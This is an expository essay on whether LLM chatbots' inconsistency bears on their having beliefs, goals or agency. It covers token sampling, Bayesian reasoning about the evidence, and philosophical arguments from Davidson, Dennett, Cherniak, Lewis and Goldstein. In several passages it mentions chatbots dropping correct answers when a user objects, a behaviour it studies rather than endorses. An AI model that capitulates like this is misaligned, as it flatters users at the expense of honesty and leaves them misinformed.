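# Inconsistent Behaviour as Evidence For or Against Agency in AI Systems

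## Kinds of inconsistency and what they could be evidence of

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. These systems behave inconsistently, meaning that the same system's answers or actions differ or conflict, whatever the cause. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, change its answer when the user rewords the question, or drop a correct answer because the user objects to it.

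Some researchers see inconsistent behaviour in AI systems as a similarity to living minds, since people and animals are inconsistent too. Others take it as a sign that there are no stable beliefs or goals behind the text a system produces. They disagree about whether these systems have agency, meaning that they act on their own goals in light of their own beliefs.

### Agency, belief and goal

A belief, in this sense, is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does in many situations. Someone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six will hurry there at a quarter to six and tell a neighbour not to bother going at seven. A goal is a state that steers behaviour towards an outcome, and does so by another route if the first one fails. If the same person finds the door locked, they will look for a pharmacy with longer hours. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never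 Be Ideally Rational*, describes an agent as considering several actions and choosing the one it expects to satisfy its desires best, given its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act to find out whether chatbots have such states.

Accounts of agency differ in their requirements. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. His requirements for having desires are stricter, and most of these systems don't meet them because designers specify their goals. Dung treats agency as having several dimensions. Language models score low on autonomy, since they act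 only when prompted, but they show some goal-directedness.

A chatbot's contradictions may bear on whether it has beliefs, but settling that would still leave open whether it feels anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives some reason to credit language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, if we understand those words in an undemanding sense, but that phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be the system) calls for greater caution. The public may be less cautious. In a survey of US adults that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT.

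### The likeness claim and the instability claim

The likeness claim is that inconsistency is typical of living minds and therefore counts as evidence of agency. Its central idea predates chatbots. Turing (1950) supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the "completely disciplined" behaviour of ordinary computation, without becoming random. He expected learning to produce some of this departure, because a learnt process whose result was completely certain could not be unlearnt.

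Evidence about people supports the same conclusion. In two experiments with 500 and 274 participants, Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, identified individuals who held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list the contradictions that critics hold against language models and observe that humans show all of them. The comparison is strongest when the shared weakness is so specific that it seems unlikely to be a coincidence. For example, people endorse an invalid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, and Lampinen and colleagues, whose work Millière and Buckner review, found the same bias in language models.

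Still, the comparison with people shows only that a system can have beliefs despite being inconsistent. It doesn't show that inconsistency is evidence of beliefs. Turing criticised an argument with a similar gap: if people lived by definite rules of conduct, they would be no better than machines; there are no such rules; so people cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow. Nor does it follow that a chatbot has a mind because minds are inconsistent and the chatbot is too. By the same reasoning, a pair of dice would have a mind. Unpredictability is no better as evidence, because a program that follows fixed rules can also be hard to predict. Turing had set up a small program of this kind on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to a number nobody had tried.

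The instability claim is that inconsistency shows a lack of stable beliefs or goals and therefore counts against agency. Its premise is that we attribute beliefs to people because beliefs stay stable as circumstances change, which lets us predict what people will do. If a chatbot's verdict changes with the phrasing of the question, it is hard to say what belief its verdicts express. Millière and Buckner report this instability across prompts as a challenge to the idea that language models have stable belief-like states.

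Goldstein sharpens the challenge. Psychologists explain human lapses by particular biases or as noise around a general tendency to choose sensibly, and a set of beliefs and desires remains once those disturbances are set aside. He argues that a language model's sensible and conflicting answers both come from the same process, selecting words according to their probabilities, so there is no disturbance to set aside and the probabilities explain the output better than beliefs would.

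That last step is open to doubt. The probabilities need explaining, and a belief-like state inside the network might be part of the explanation. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from a model's training to predict text that predicting text is all it does. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the most capable models they tested, they could use one inferred number per case to predict responses to 16 different prompts with high accuracy. They read this number as a degree of belief. Something in these models seems to stay the same across prompts, at least in decisions of that type. Whether that is enough depends on how consistent a mind has to be, which philosophers disagree about.

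### How a language model produces text

Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), describes the question that a user in effect puts to the model: here is a fragment of text, so which words are likely to come next? The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

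Goldstein uses the fragment "long explanations of AI are". Suppose the network gives "dull" a probability of 0.4, and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. The network outputs only these probabilities, and a separate step picks one word. Greedy selection takes the most probable token, so the output is "dull" every time. Sampling, which ChatGPT uses, chooses at random according to the probabilities, so "dull" comes up in about four runs out of ten.

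A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely options. In the usual scheme, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 "dull" rises to about 0.47 and the other two fall to about 0.26. At T = 2 the three move closer together, to roughly 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy selection.

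The program then appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Each random choice therefore becomes part of the input for every later one, so an early choice between "yes" and "no" can change the rest of the answer, including the reasons it gives. Earlier replies affect later ones in the same way, because the program feeds the whole exchange back in each time the user writes. In the basic arrangement, that text is the only record of what came before.

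A model's answers can therefore vary because of the random draw or because of the input. The draw alone can make them disagree often. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Two separate runs on the same input will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, almost as often as two coin tosses, although nothing in the network has changed.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

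**Scatter** is the difference between runs that had the same input. For example, a user might ask a chatbot in two new conversations, in the same words, whether a sentence needs a comma, and get "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Random sampling has more chances to affect the answer when a model writes out its reasoning first. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and then asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model happened to produce.

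**Change with irrelevant wording** occurs when, for example, a shopper prefers mince labelled "90% lean" to the same mince labelled "10% fat". Smolin and Wilder gave language models a similar choice in three versions. In one, they told the model to act if the probability of an event was above a third. In another, they told it that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they offered it a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. All three call for the same decision if the goal is the best average result. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they acted on the bet, while the strongest models showed little difference between versions. Smolin and Wilder decline to call the effect irrational, because a dislike of risk could justify extra caution about bets. Whether a change of wording is irrelevant therefore depends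 partly on what the system might be trying to achieve.

**Change with relevant context**, or context sensitivity, is inconsistency only in the neutral sense. A man recommends the steakhouse to his brother and a different restaurant to a vegetarian colleague. A chatbot suggests ibuprofen for a headache, then changes its advice when the user adds that she takes blood thinners. An agent that could not do this would be a poor one. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues extend the point to ethics in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and find cases where departing from each is justified. But anything in the input can influence the output, whether or not it should. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points this out and adds that economists and psychologists face the same problem when they try to find out what people believe.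 Distinguishing sensitivity to context from a mere effect of wording requires tests designed for that purpose.

**Contradiction or reversal within one conversation** can be observed in a single run. To use the example in Sommer and Lombrozo's title, a person might agree that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair, and then deny that whales have any. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports a test modelled on the game of twenty questions, in which the model had to secretly choose a target and answer "yes" or "no" to guesses. The target implied by its answers shifted from turn to turn. This may be because of how chatbots work. If the conversation contains no record of a choice, each new answer only has to fit the text so far, and there may never have been a definite target.

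Reversals under pressure, as when a user asks "are you sure?" and the chatbot withdraws its answer, are harder to judge. Giving way is sensible for someone who was unsure to begin with, but not for someone with good grounds for certainty. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* turns this into a requirement that, on average, a model should not defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low, however deferential it is overall. A model that meets this requirement may still contradict itself quite often, but that alone would not make its behaviour incoherent. The word "incoherent" is best kept for conflict that no reasonable set of beliefs and goals could explain, even in context.

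### When inconsistency is evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio:

P(observation | the system is an agent) ÷ P(observation | the system is not an agent)

The updated odds of the hypothesis are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above one favours agency, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged.

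In an invented example, an observer thinks it 20% likely that a certain chatbot is an agent, which makes the odds 1 to 4. The chatbot then proves inconsistent in some way. Agents nearly always do, so the probability of this is 0.9 if the chatbot is an agent. A text generator with no beliefs or goals would nearly always be inconsistent too, so the probability is also 0.9 if the chatbot is one of those. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds don't change and the observer should stay at 20%. The likeness claim is based on only the first probability, and the instability claim on only the second.

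The observer might instead look for a particular pattern, in which answers change when the relevant facts change but not when only the wording does. If the probability of this pattern is 0.6 for an agent and 0.1 for a system that is not one, the likelihood ratio is 6. Seeing the pattern then raises the odds of agency from 1:4 to 6:4, or from 20% to 60%. If the pattern does not appear, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, and the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. The observer therefore learns more from how the answers vary than from the mere fact that they vary, which would leave the estimate at 20%.

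In real cases, the second probability is the hard one to estimate, because it depends on what the system would be if it were not an agent. Dice would almost never reproduce the human habit of judging arguments less strictly when their conclusions are believable, but a network trained on billions of human sentences might well do so without any goals of its own, because the habit is present in the text. If the probability of a humanlike pattern given no agency is 0.5 rather than the 0.1 the observer had assumed, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and the estimate rises from 20% to about 23%. Humanlike mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of agency in a language model than in an animal that has never been exposed to human text.

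## Philosophical arguments about how consistent a mind must be

A chatbot's contradictions are evidence against its agency only if an agent would be unlikely to contradict itself in that way. Philosophers disagree about how much contradiction a mind can contain. Some hold that anything with beliefs must be mostly rational, while others require only that it resolve some of its contradictions. Some older arguments connect the capacity for error with intelligence.

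### Belief against a background of rationality

Davidson (2004) sets one of the strictest consistency requirements in *Problems of Rationality*, which includes his essays "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) and "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985). He begins with what makes a belief the particular belief it is. Nobody can think that a piece of ice is melting without many other beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and made of water. There would also be little reason to call something a belief about rain if it never inclined a person who wanted to stay dry to take an umbrella.

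An interpreter therefore works out what a person believes by finding a pattern in which most of the beliefs fit together, and cannot list the beliefs first and check whether they fit afterwards. Davidson concludes that anything with beliefs is mostly rational, and that this is a condition of having beliefs at all, which no experiment could overturn.

Davidson allows for many local failures of rationality. In one of his examples, a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he worries that it may be sticking out, so he gets off and goes back to return it to the path. This goes against his own judgement that the trip isn't worth the trouble, but we can understand it because the rest of his thinking makes sense. He thinks the branch might hurt someone, wants to prevent that, and knows how to get back to the park. For Davidson, irrationality is a conflict with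 standards that the person already has, so a creature with no such standards couldn't be irrational.

Davidson gives no list of the principles a thinker must follow, and one of his examples shows how hard it would be to write one. A tenant can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, since each step up costs little. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because that difference in rent is too much. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive, and a common objection is that they expose her to a money pump, in which she pays a little to swap small for medium, a little more to swap medium for large, and more again to go back to small, ending where she began with less money. Davidson imagines her answering that she prefers the small house to the large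 one only when those are the only two choices, and that she takes the large one when all three are available.

Her answer explains her apparently conflicting choices as a policy that depends on the options. Davidson still thinks that everyone subscribes to the principles of decision theory, so a person who breaks them breaks her own principles. But he admits he might have trouble explaining to her why her policy is irrational. A researcher who finds intransitive choices in a language model faces the same difficulty.

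A chatbot could contradict itself a few times and still meet Davidson's requirement. If it says that whales are mammals, that they suckle their young and that they come up to breathe, and then denies that mammals have hair, we still know what it is talking about. Contradictions would disqualify it only if they were so widespread that we could no longer tell what any of its answers were about. Consistency would not be enough to qualify it, either. In an essay on Turing's test, Davidson argues that a typed conversation cannot show that a computer means anything by its words, because an interpreter has to see which things in a shared world cause the computer to produce them.

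### Rationality as a tool for prediction

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent could work from the computer's physical state, or take what Dennett calls the design stance and work from its program. Both are impractical with a good program. It is easier to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

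The intentional stance depends on assuming rationality. If an observer credits a mouse with the belief that a cat is waiting on the left, but allows that it might respond stupidly, the observer can't predict which way it will run. According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, people first revise what they think the other person knew (perhaps he didn't hear) or how much he cared about various goals, and only later doubt that he is rational. In extreme cases they give up the intentional stance and look for patterns of response, as they would with a machine. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, recommends starting from perfect rationality, which includes having no contradictory beliefs, and revising downwards as the evidence requires.

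In the 1971 paper, Dennett leaves open whether a chess computer really has beliefs. Ten years later he claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. By this standard, inconsistency counts against a chatbot to the extent that it spoils predictions. If the chatbot changes its advice about a painkiller after learning of the user's other medicine, an observer can explain the change in the usual way, by the new information. If it gives opposite answers in two runs with the same information and instructions, an observer can at best predict how often each answer will come up. Goldstein's proof that language models can never be ideally rational concerns conflicts of this second kind.

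Goldstein and Levinstein likewise treat the crucial question for chatbots as whether their text is stable enough that promoting goals is the best explanation of it. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Dennett may overstate how much prediction depends on rationality. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One observer expects the robot to act rationally. Another relies on the rule that whenever the robot wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen, but only the first assumes it is rational.

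The rule could even be a bad one. Suppose the robot believes that today is laundry day, and that if today is Friday, it is laundry day. It concludes that today is Friday, which doesn't follow, since there may be other laundry days. An observer who knows the robot reasons this way can still predict the conclusion. Datteri adds that the reverse is also possible, since we can treat a thermostat as well suited to the goal of keeping a room warm without crediting it with desires.

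Datteri writes about the mental states people attribute to robots and takes no position on whether robots have them. A follower of Davidson could reply that the observer understands the bad inference only because the robot's other states have sensible effects. If "believing that the station is in the kitchen" made the robot spin round on Mondays and play music on Tuesdays, the observer would have no reason to call the state a belief about a kitchen. Datteri's example still shows that a system can reason badly in a regular way and remain predictable, so bad reasoning alone doesn't rule out beliefs.

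### The argument that ChatGPT does not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, turn the requirement of rationality into an argument about a particular system:

1. If ChatGPT is a thinker at all, it is not a rational one, meaning that it fails to respond to its evidence as it should.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because, if ChatGPT did think, it would be both rational and not rational. So a critic has to reject one of the premises or show that "rational" changes meaning between them.

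The premise about thinkers is false if it means that they always respond correctly to their evidence. Davidson tells of coming home from work in Princeton and walking into the house next door by mistake. He found a neighbour's wife in what he took to be his living room, and she offered him a drink. He noticed that the furniture had moved and that much of it was new, but he found an explanation for each oddity until he realised where he was. He was certainly thinking, even though he responded badly to a good deal of evidence.

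A more plausible version is that thinkers mostly respond correctly to their evidence. Stoljar and Zhang would then need to show that ChatGPT usually responds wrongly to its evidence, and a collection of striking mistakes would not be enough. "By their nature" might instead mean what it means in "dogs by nature have four legs". A dog with three legs is still a dog, so on this reading ChatGPT might still be a thinker, though a defective one.

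Inconsistency is also only indirect evidence that a system responds incorrectly. If it gives opposite answers on the same evidence, and the evidence settles the question, one answer is wrong. But a chatbot that said in every conversation that the earth is flat would be consistent, and it would respond to the evidence worse than one that sometimes said the earth is round.

It is also unclear what ChatGPT's evidence is. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note that people get evidence by perceiving the world and learning from others, but find it hard to say what would count as evidence for a language model. They call something irrational if it falls short of standards that apply to it, and arational if those standards don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational.

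Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to predict text is arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it. A false belief is defective in a way that falsely imagining you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not. The function of a purely predictive model's internal states is to match its training text, whether or not the text is true. Since that text is full of contradictions, a model that matches it well may contradict itself too. Further training that rewards true answers gives the model's states the function of being true. A standard of consistency then applies, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

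The same argument extends to degrees of belief, or credences. To measure a model's credence in a statement p, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it whether p is the case and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence in p = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose that, when asked whether a bridge is open, a model assents with probability 0.3, dissents with probability 0.2 and avoids the question with probability 0.5. Its credence that the bridge is open is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the same method gives a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is not open, the two credences are incoherent because they add up to more than one. A common way to score credences is to add up their squared distances from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so that lower scores are better. Whether or not the bridge is open, the model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while a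 credence of 0.5 in each statement would score 0.50. So a system that aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherent credences whatever the facts are.

But a chatbot trained this way may contradict itself either because it fails to be coherent or because it learned its contradictory training text well. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion study that sought to separate these explanations by training a new model on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's internal probabilities appeared to follow the amount of incoherence in the text, which they regard as largely favourable to the view that rational standards influence the model. When the researchers tried to change the model's beliefs, however, the results fell far short of ideal reasoning.

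In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) respond to Stoljar and Zhang by suggesting that rational standards might not apply to some kinds of thinking. One thought can bring up another by association, as "salt" brings up "pepper", without being a reason for it. Gottlieb and colleagues consider it likely that language models, if they think at all, have purely associative minds. Davidson also holds that association need not be irrational. Someone who hums a tune to remember a name isn't being irrational, although the tune is no reason to believe that the name is correct.

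If a purely associative mind is possible, a thinker need not be rational, and the argument against ChatGPT fails. Agency would still need a separate defence, because an agent acts for the sake of its goals. In a mind where thoughts only bring up other thoughts, a goal and a belief could lead to the right action only if they happened to be associated with it. Irrelevant changes in wording should also easily sway such a mind, because different words have different associations. The reply therefore allows that a chatbot could think, but it concedes much of the case against the chatbot being an agent.

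### Minimal rationality

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that perfect consistency is an impossible standard for any finite creature. A set of n unrelated beliefs has 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsity, and the simplest test of consistency checks them one by one. Cherniak calculated that a computer able to check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could test only 138 beliefs in twenty billion years, far fewer than any person has.

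He replaced the ideal with a weaker condition. An agent must make some of the useful inferences from its beliefs, though not necessarily all, remove some of the contradictions that arise, and take some of the actions that would serve its desires. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't want to die holds a burning match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that the match is burning and that an open flame can ignite petrol, and he fails to connect the two. This is a terrible lapse, but it doesn't show that he lacks beliefs about petrol.

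Cherniak's condition is easier to apply to machines than perfect rationality, because a system clearly fails it if it never makes obvious inferences and never removes a contradiction. But the condition requires only some inferences and some corrections. As stated, a chatbot that corrects one contradiction in a thousand meets it, and a program that changes its answers at random might too. To rule out such a program, the condition must also require that a system revise its answers more often when they conflict than when they don't.

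### Fragmented belief

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs. He used to believe that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis did not believe every statement. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the east-west street, another contained the north-south railway, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were roughly parallel, so no fragment contained the whole contradiction. When Lewis finally brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

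Davidson makes a similar proposal for cases such as the man with the branch. He also thinks that a person can believe a statement and separately believe its opposite, but that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction. A divided mind can hold the two beliefs without putting them together.

Fragmentation is an attractive account of language models because their answers depend heavily on the preceding text. If a chatbot places a town's railway station north of the river when giving a walking route and south of it when discussing local history, it might have two maps of the town.

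Without limits on its use, however, the idea of fragmented beliefs could excuse any inconsistency. If a chatbot has answered a hundred questions and many of the answers conflict, we could assign each answer to its own fragment. Every fragment would be consistent, since a single answer rarely contradicts itself. This account would fit all hundred answers but would not help us predict the next one, and the same method would let us attribute fragmented beliefs to dice.

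Davidson requires each part of a divided mind to be more consistent than the whole and to contain a supporting structure of beliefs and desires. He knew that division was in tension with his main argument, since an interpreter needs consistency to identify any beliefs, and he treated division as a matter of degree. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which crediting anything with mental states is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A fragment containing only one answer fails this condition because it has no separate episodes to bring together.

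The two maps have to explain much more than the chatbot's answers about the station. In every conversation about walking routes, what it says about the bridge, the market and the directions between them should fit a station north of the river. We should also be able to tell from the topic or the kind of task which map is in use before we see the answer, because the fragments explain nothing if we need the answer to work out which one was active.

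Scatter is especially hard to explain with fragments. Lewis's fragments became active in different situations, but two runs with the same input are in the same situation, so the situation can't activate a different fragment in each. The random draw could still do this by choosing an early word that puts the rest of the reply on a different track. Everything after that word might then be consistent within each run, but the word itself would still be chosen by chance, and no belief in either fragment would explain the choice.

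### Error as a mark of mind

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He had proved that no machine can correctly decide, for every mathematical formula, whether it is provable. A machine that never makes a mistake must therefore leave some of these questions unanswered. If we let it try uncertain methods, it may answer more of them, but some of its answers will be wrong. Turing asked for fair play for machines, because mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we give them another chance.

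His argument supports tolerating a machine's mistakes because they come from a method that also solves problems. The solved problems, rather than the mistakes, count as evidence of intelligence.

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains a true statement that the system cannot prove. In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), J. R. Lucas argued that a person can see that this statement is true, so no machine working by such a system is equivalent to a human mind. Many philosophers reject this argument, partly because seeing that the statement is true requires knowing that the system is consistent, and people may not know that about a system as complicated as themselves.

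Gödel's proof applies only to consistent systems, and Lucas reports Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the proof would not apply. Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because their contradictions are mistakes that they give up when they recognise them. He argued that a truly inconsistent machine would go on affirming both sides of a contradiction and, since everything follows from a contradiction, would accept any statement at all.

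This criterion doesn't depend on his argument from Gödel, and it is more useful here than the fact that people make mistakes. It is somewhat too strict, because people often notice a contradiction and explain it away. Cherniak's condition, that an agent sometimes removes some of its contradictions, is closer to what people do.

Chatbots seem to meet Lucas's criterion easily, since they will often apologise and withdraw an answer when a user points out that it conflicts with another. But some also apologise when the user objects to a correct answer. If a chatbot gives way equally often whether or not there is a contradiction, it is responding to the objection rather than the contradiction. A fair test would therefore include unfounded objections, and would also check whether corrections last. Lewis had a new belief about Nassau Street after he noticed his mistake, but a chatbot whose only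 record of the correction is the current conversation may make the same mistake in the next one. A single failure to notice a contradiction would still prove little, since people also sometimes fail at things they are able to do.

### Unified agency

In "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" (2023), David Chalmers raised the worry that language models don't behave like unified agents. They can take on many personas and often seem to have no stable beliefs or goals of their own beyond predicting text. Chalmers was asking about consciousness, which many people think requires some unity, but his observation bears more directly on agency. If a model argues for a policy as one persona and against it as another, it is hard to say which view is its own.

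Chalmers gave three replies. The first was that a mind can have a good deal of disunity, since people with dissociative identity disorder are highly disunified and still conscious. The second was that a single model might support several agents, depending on the prompt. The third, which he considered the most constructive, was that developers could build more unified systems, for example by training a model on one individual's data so that it models a single agent.

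These replies lead to different conclusions about present systems. The comparison with dissociation shows that unity isn't necessary, but there is plenty of other evidence that people with the disorder are agents, including their bodies and lives of purposeful action. If one model supports several agents, contradictions between the characters count against agency no more than disagreements between people do, provided that each character is stable enough to count as an agent. On the reply that future systems may be more unified, the objection holds for the models Chalmers was describing but may not hold for later ones.

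### What each side has to defend

Anyone who argues from inconsistency that an AI system is not an agent has to defend a standard of consistency that people meet and the system fails. Perfect consistency is not such a standard, because people fail it too. Under Davidson's standard, a background of rationality, the critic has to show that the system's contradictions are so widespread that we cannot tell what its answers are about. Lucas's criterion is whether a mind gives up contradictions because they are contradictions, so the critic has to show that the system does not do this.

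Someone who argues that inconsistency makes an AI system resemble living minds has to defend a different premise, that the system is inconsistent in a way that would be less likely if it had no beliefs or goals. Cherniak and Lewis don't support that premise, because they explain only how a creature that already has beliefs can contradict itself. Selective correction is a better candidate, since dice can give inconsistent results but cannot correct them. But a language model might have learned to correct itself from human text, where people do so constantly, so the defender would also have to show that the corrections affect what the system does next.

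## Why sampled answers conflict, and which thing counts as the agent

Goldstein argues that a language model will contradict itself even if its probabilities are perfectly sensible, because picking words by their probability is a poor way to produce consistent answers. Most of the conflicts he describes are between separate conversations. How much they count against agency therefore depends on whether one agent gave all the answers or each conversation has its own agent.

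### Three answers that cannot all be true

The proof assumes semantic coherence, which means that the probabilities a model gives to different pieces of text are consistent with how their meanings are related. Suppose a user asks whether a parcel will arrive on Monday, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4. If the user asks instead whether the parcel will fail to arrive on Monday, the model should give "no" a probability of 0.4. Real models sometimes violate this assumption. Researchers found that a model trained on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space could not name her when asked who the first woman in space was. Goldstein notes that GPT-4 made this kind of mistake much less often than GPT-3, and he assumes that an ideally rational model would never make it.

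His first example uses two statements that can't both be true, such as "the parcel will arrive on Monday" and "the parcel will arrive on Tuesday". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for Monday, 0.4 for Tuesday and 0.8 for "Monday or Tuesday". These probabilities are consistent, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But a program that always takes the most likely answer will reply "no", "no" and "yes" every time, and those answers can't all be true.

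If the program samples each answer independently, it gives that set of answers with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. Other sets conflict too, such as "yes" to both days. Only three of the eight possible sets are consistent, and their probabilities add up to 0.456, so the answers conflict about 54% of the time. In this example, sampling produces conflicts less often than always taking the likeliest answer, but it can also give opposite answers when the same question is asked more than once.

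Whether the three answers are irrational depends on what "no" means. Some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, in which case someone unsure about Monday shouldn't say "no". Others think it is fine to give a best guess, and best guesses can conflict. Someone can reasonably think that the parcel probably won't come on Monday, probably won't come on Tuesday, and probably will come on one of the two. Goldstein accepts that this example won't persuade everyone, and he puts more weight on cases where the answers are bets and choices.

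### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone is willing to accept one by one but that together lose them money whatever happens. To construct one, Goldstein imagines a model that is unsure how likely the two arrival days are. It divides its probability among three forecasts, each of which is consistent:

| Forecast | Model's probability for the forecast | Monday | Tuesday | Monday or Tuesday |
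|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When a user asks how likely Monday is, the most likely reply is "30%", from forecast 1. For Tuesday it is "40%", from the same forecast. For "Monday or Tuesday", forecasts 2 and 3 both give 30%, so that reply has a probability of 0.6. A program that always gives the most likely reply will therefore output 30%, 40% and 30%, although the last figure should be 70%, the sum of the other two.

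The model is then put in a casino where each bet pays $100 if its statement is true. For each bet, the model has to name the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell. At the prices above, it buys the Monday bet for $30 and the Tuesday bet for $40, and sells the "Monday or Tuesday" bet for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If the parcel comes on Monday or Tuesday, the model wins $100 on that day's bet and owes $100 on the bet it sold. If the parcel comes later, no bet pays, so the model loses $40 in every case.

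A person with the same doubts could avoid this by averaging the forecasts. Monday gets 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, Tuesday gets 25% by the same method, and "Monday or Tuesday" gets their sum, 46%.

The example works only because no forecast has a probability above one half. If the model gave forecast 1 a probability of 0.6, the most likely reply would always come from that forecast, and the three prices would be consistent. So the word "never" in the paper's title depends on the claim that models stay this uncertain, at least about some subjects.

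### Preferences that form a cycle

The same thing can happen with preferences. With drinks in place of Goldstein's letters, a model might divide its probability among four orders of preference:

- tea, coffee, water: 0.4
- coffee, water, tea: 0.2
- water, tea, coffee: 0.2
- water, coffee, tea: 0.2

Tea comes before coffee in the first and third orders, so "tea" has a probability of 0.6 when the choice is tea or coffee. By the same addition, coffee beats water with probability 0.6, and water beats tea with probability 0.6. The most likely answers therefore form a cycle. A vote among five people can produce the same cycle if two have the first order and the other three each have a different one of the remaining orders. Every voter is consistent, but a majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea.

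A model with such preferences can be exploited by a money pump, as Davidson's tenant could be. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites studies that used money pumps and Dutch books to exploit actual language models, and describes such failures as correctable.

If the three answers are sampled independently, they form this cycle with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so some cycle appears in 28% of cases. Goldstein's claim that a sampling model is exploitable as soon as it gives any probability to two different orders is too strong if a trader asks about each pair only once. For example, a model that samples either "tea, coffee, water" or "coffee, tea, water" always puts water last, so its three answers can't form a cycle. To exploit it, the trader would have to ask "tea or coffee?" repeatedly and charge for a swap each time the answer changed.

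### What he infers about belief and desire

On the strictest view, a system has beliefs and desires only if some set of probabilities and values would justify all of its choices. No values can justify a cycle of preferences, because tea can't be worth more than coffee, coffee more than water, and water more than tea. Goldstein thinks this view is too strict, since people may have some cyclical preferences too. A few cycles would only slightly weaken the case that a system has beliefs and desires if one set of them explained nearly all its other choices.

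He expects language models to fail more widely than that, because failures can arise wherever a model spreads its probability over several answers, and models do this all the time. He concludes that anyone who attributes beliefs and desires to explain behaviour has serious grounds for doubting that language models could ever have them. But he leaves open how often cycles occur. They will be rare if a model's possible orders of preference mostly agree, and he suggests measuring whether models are coherent as often as people are.

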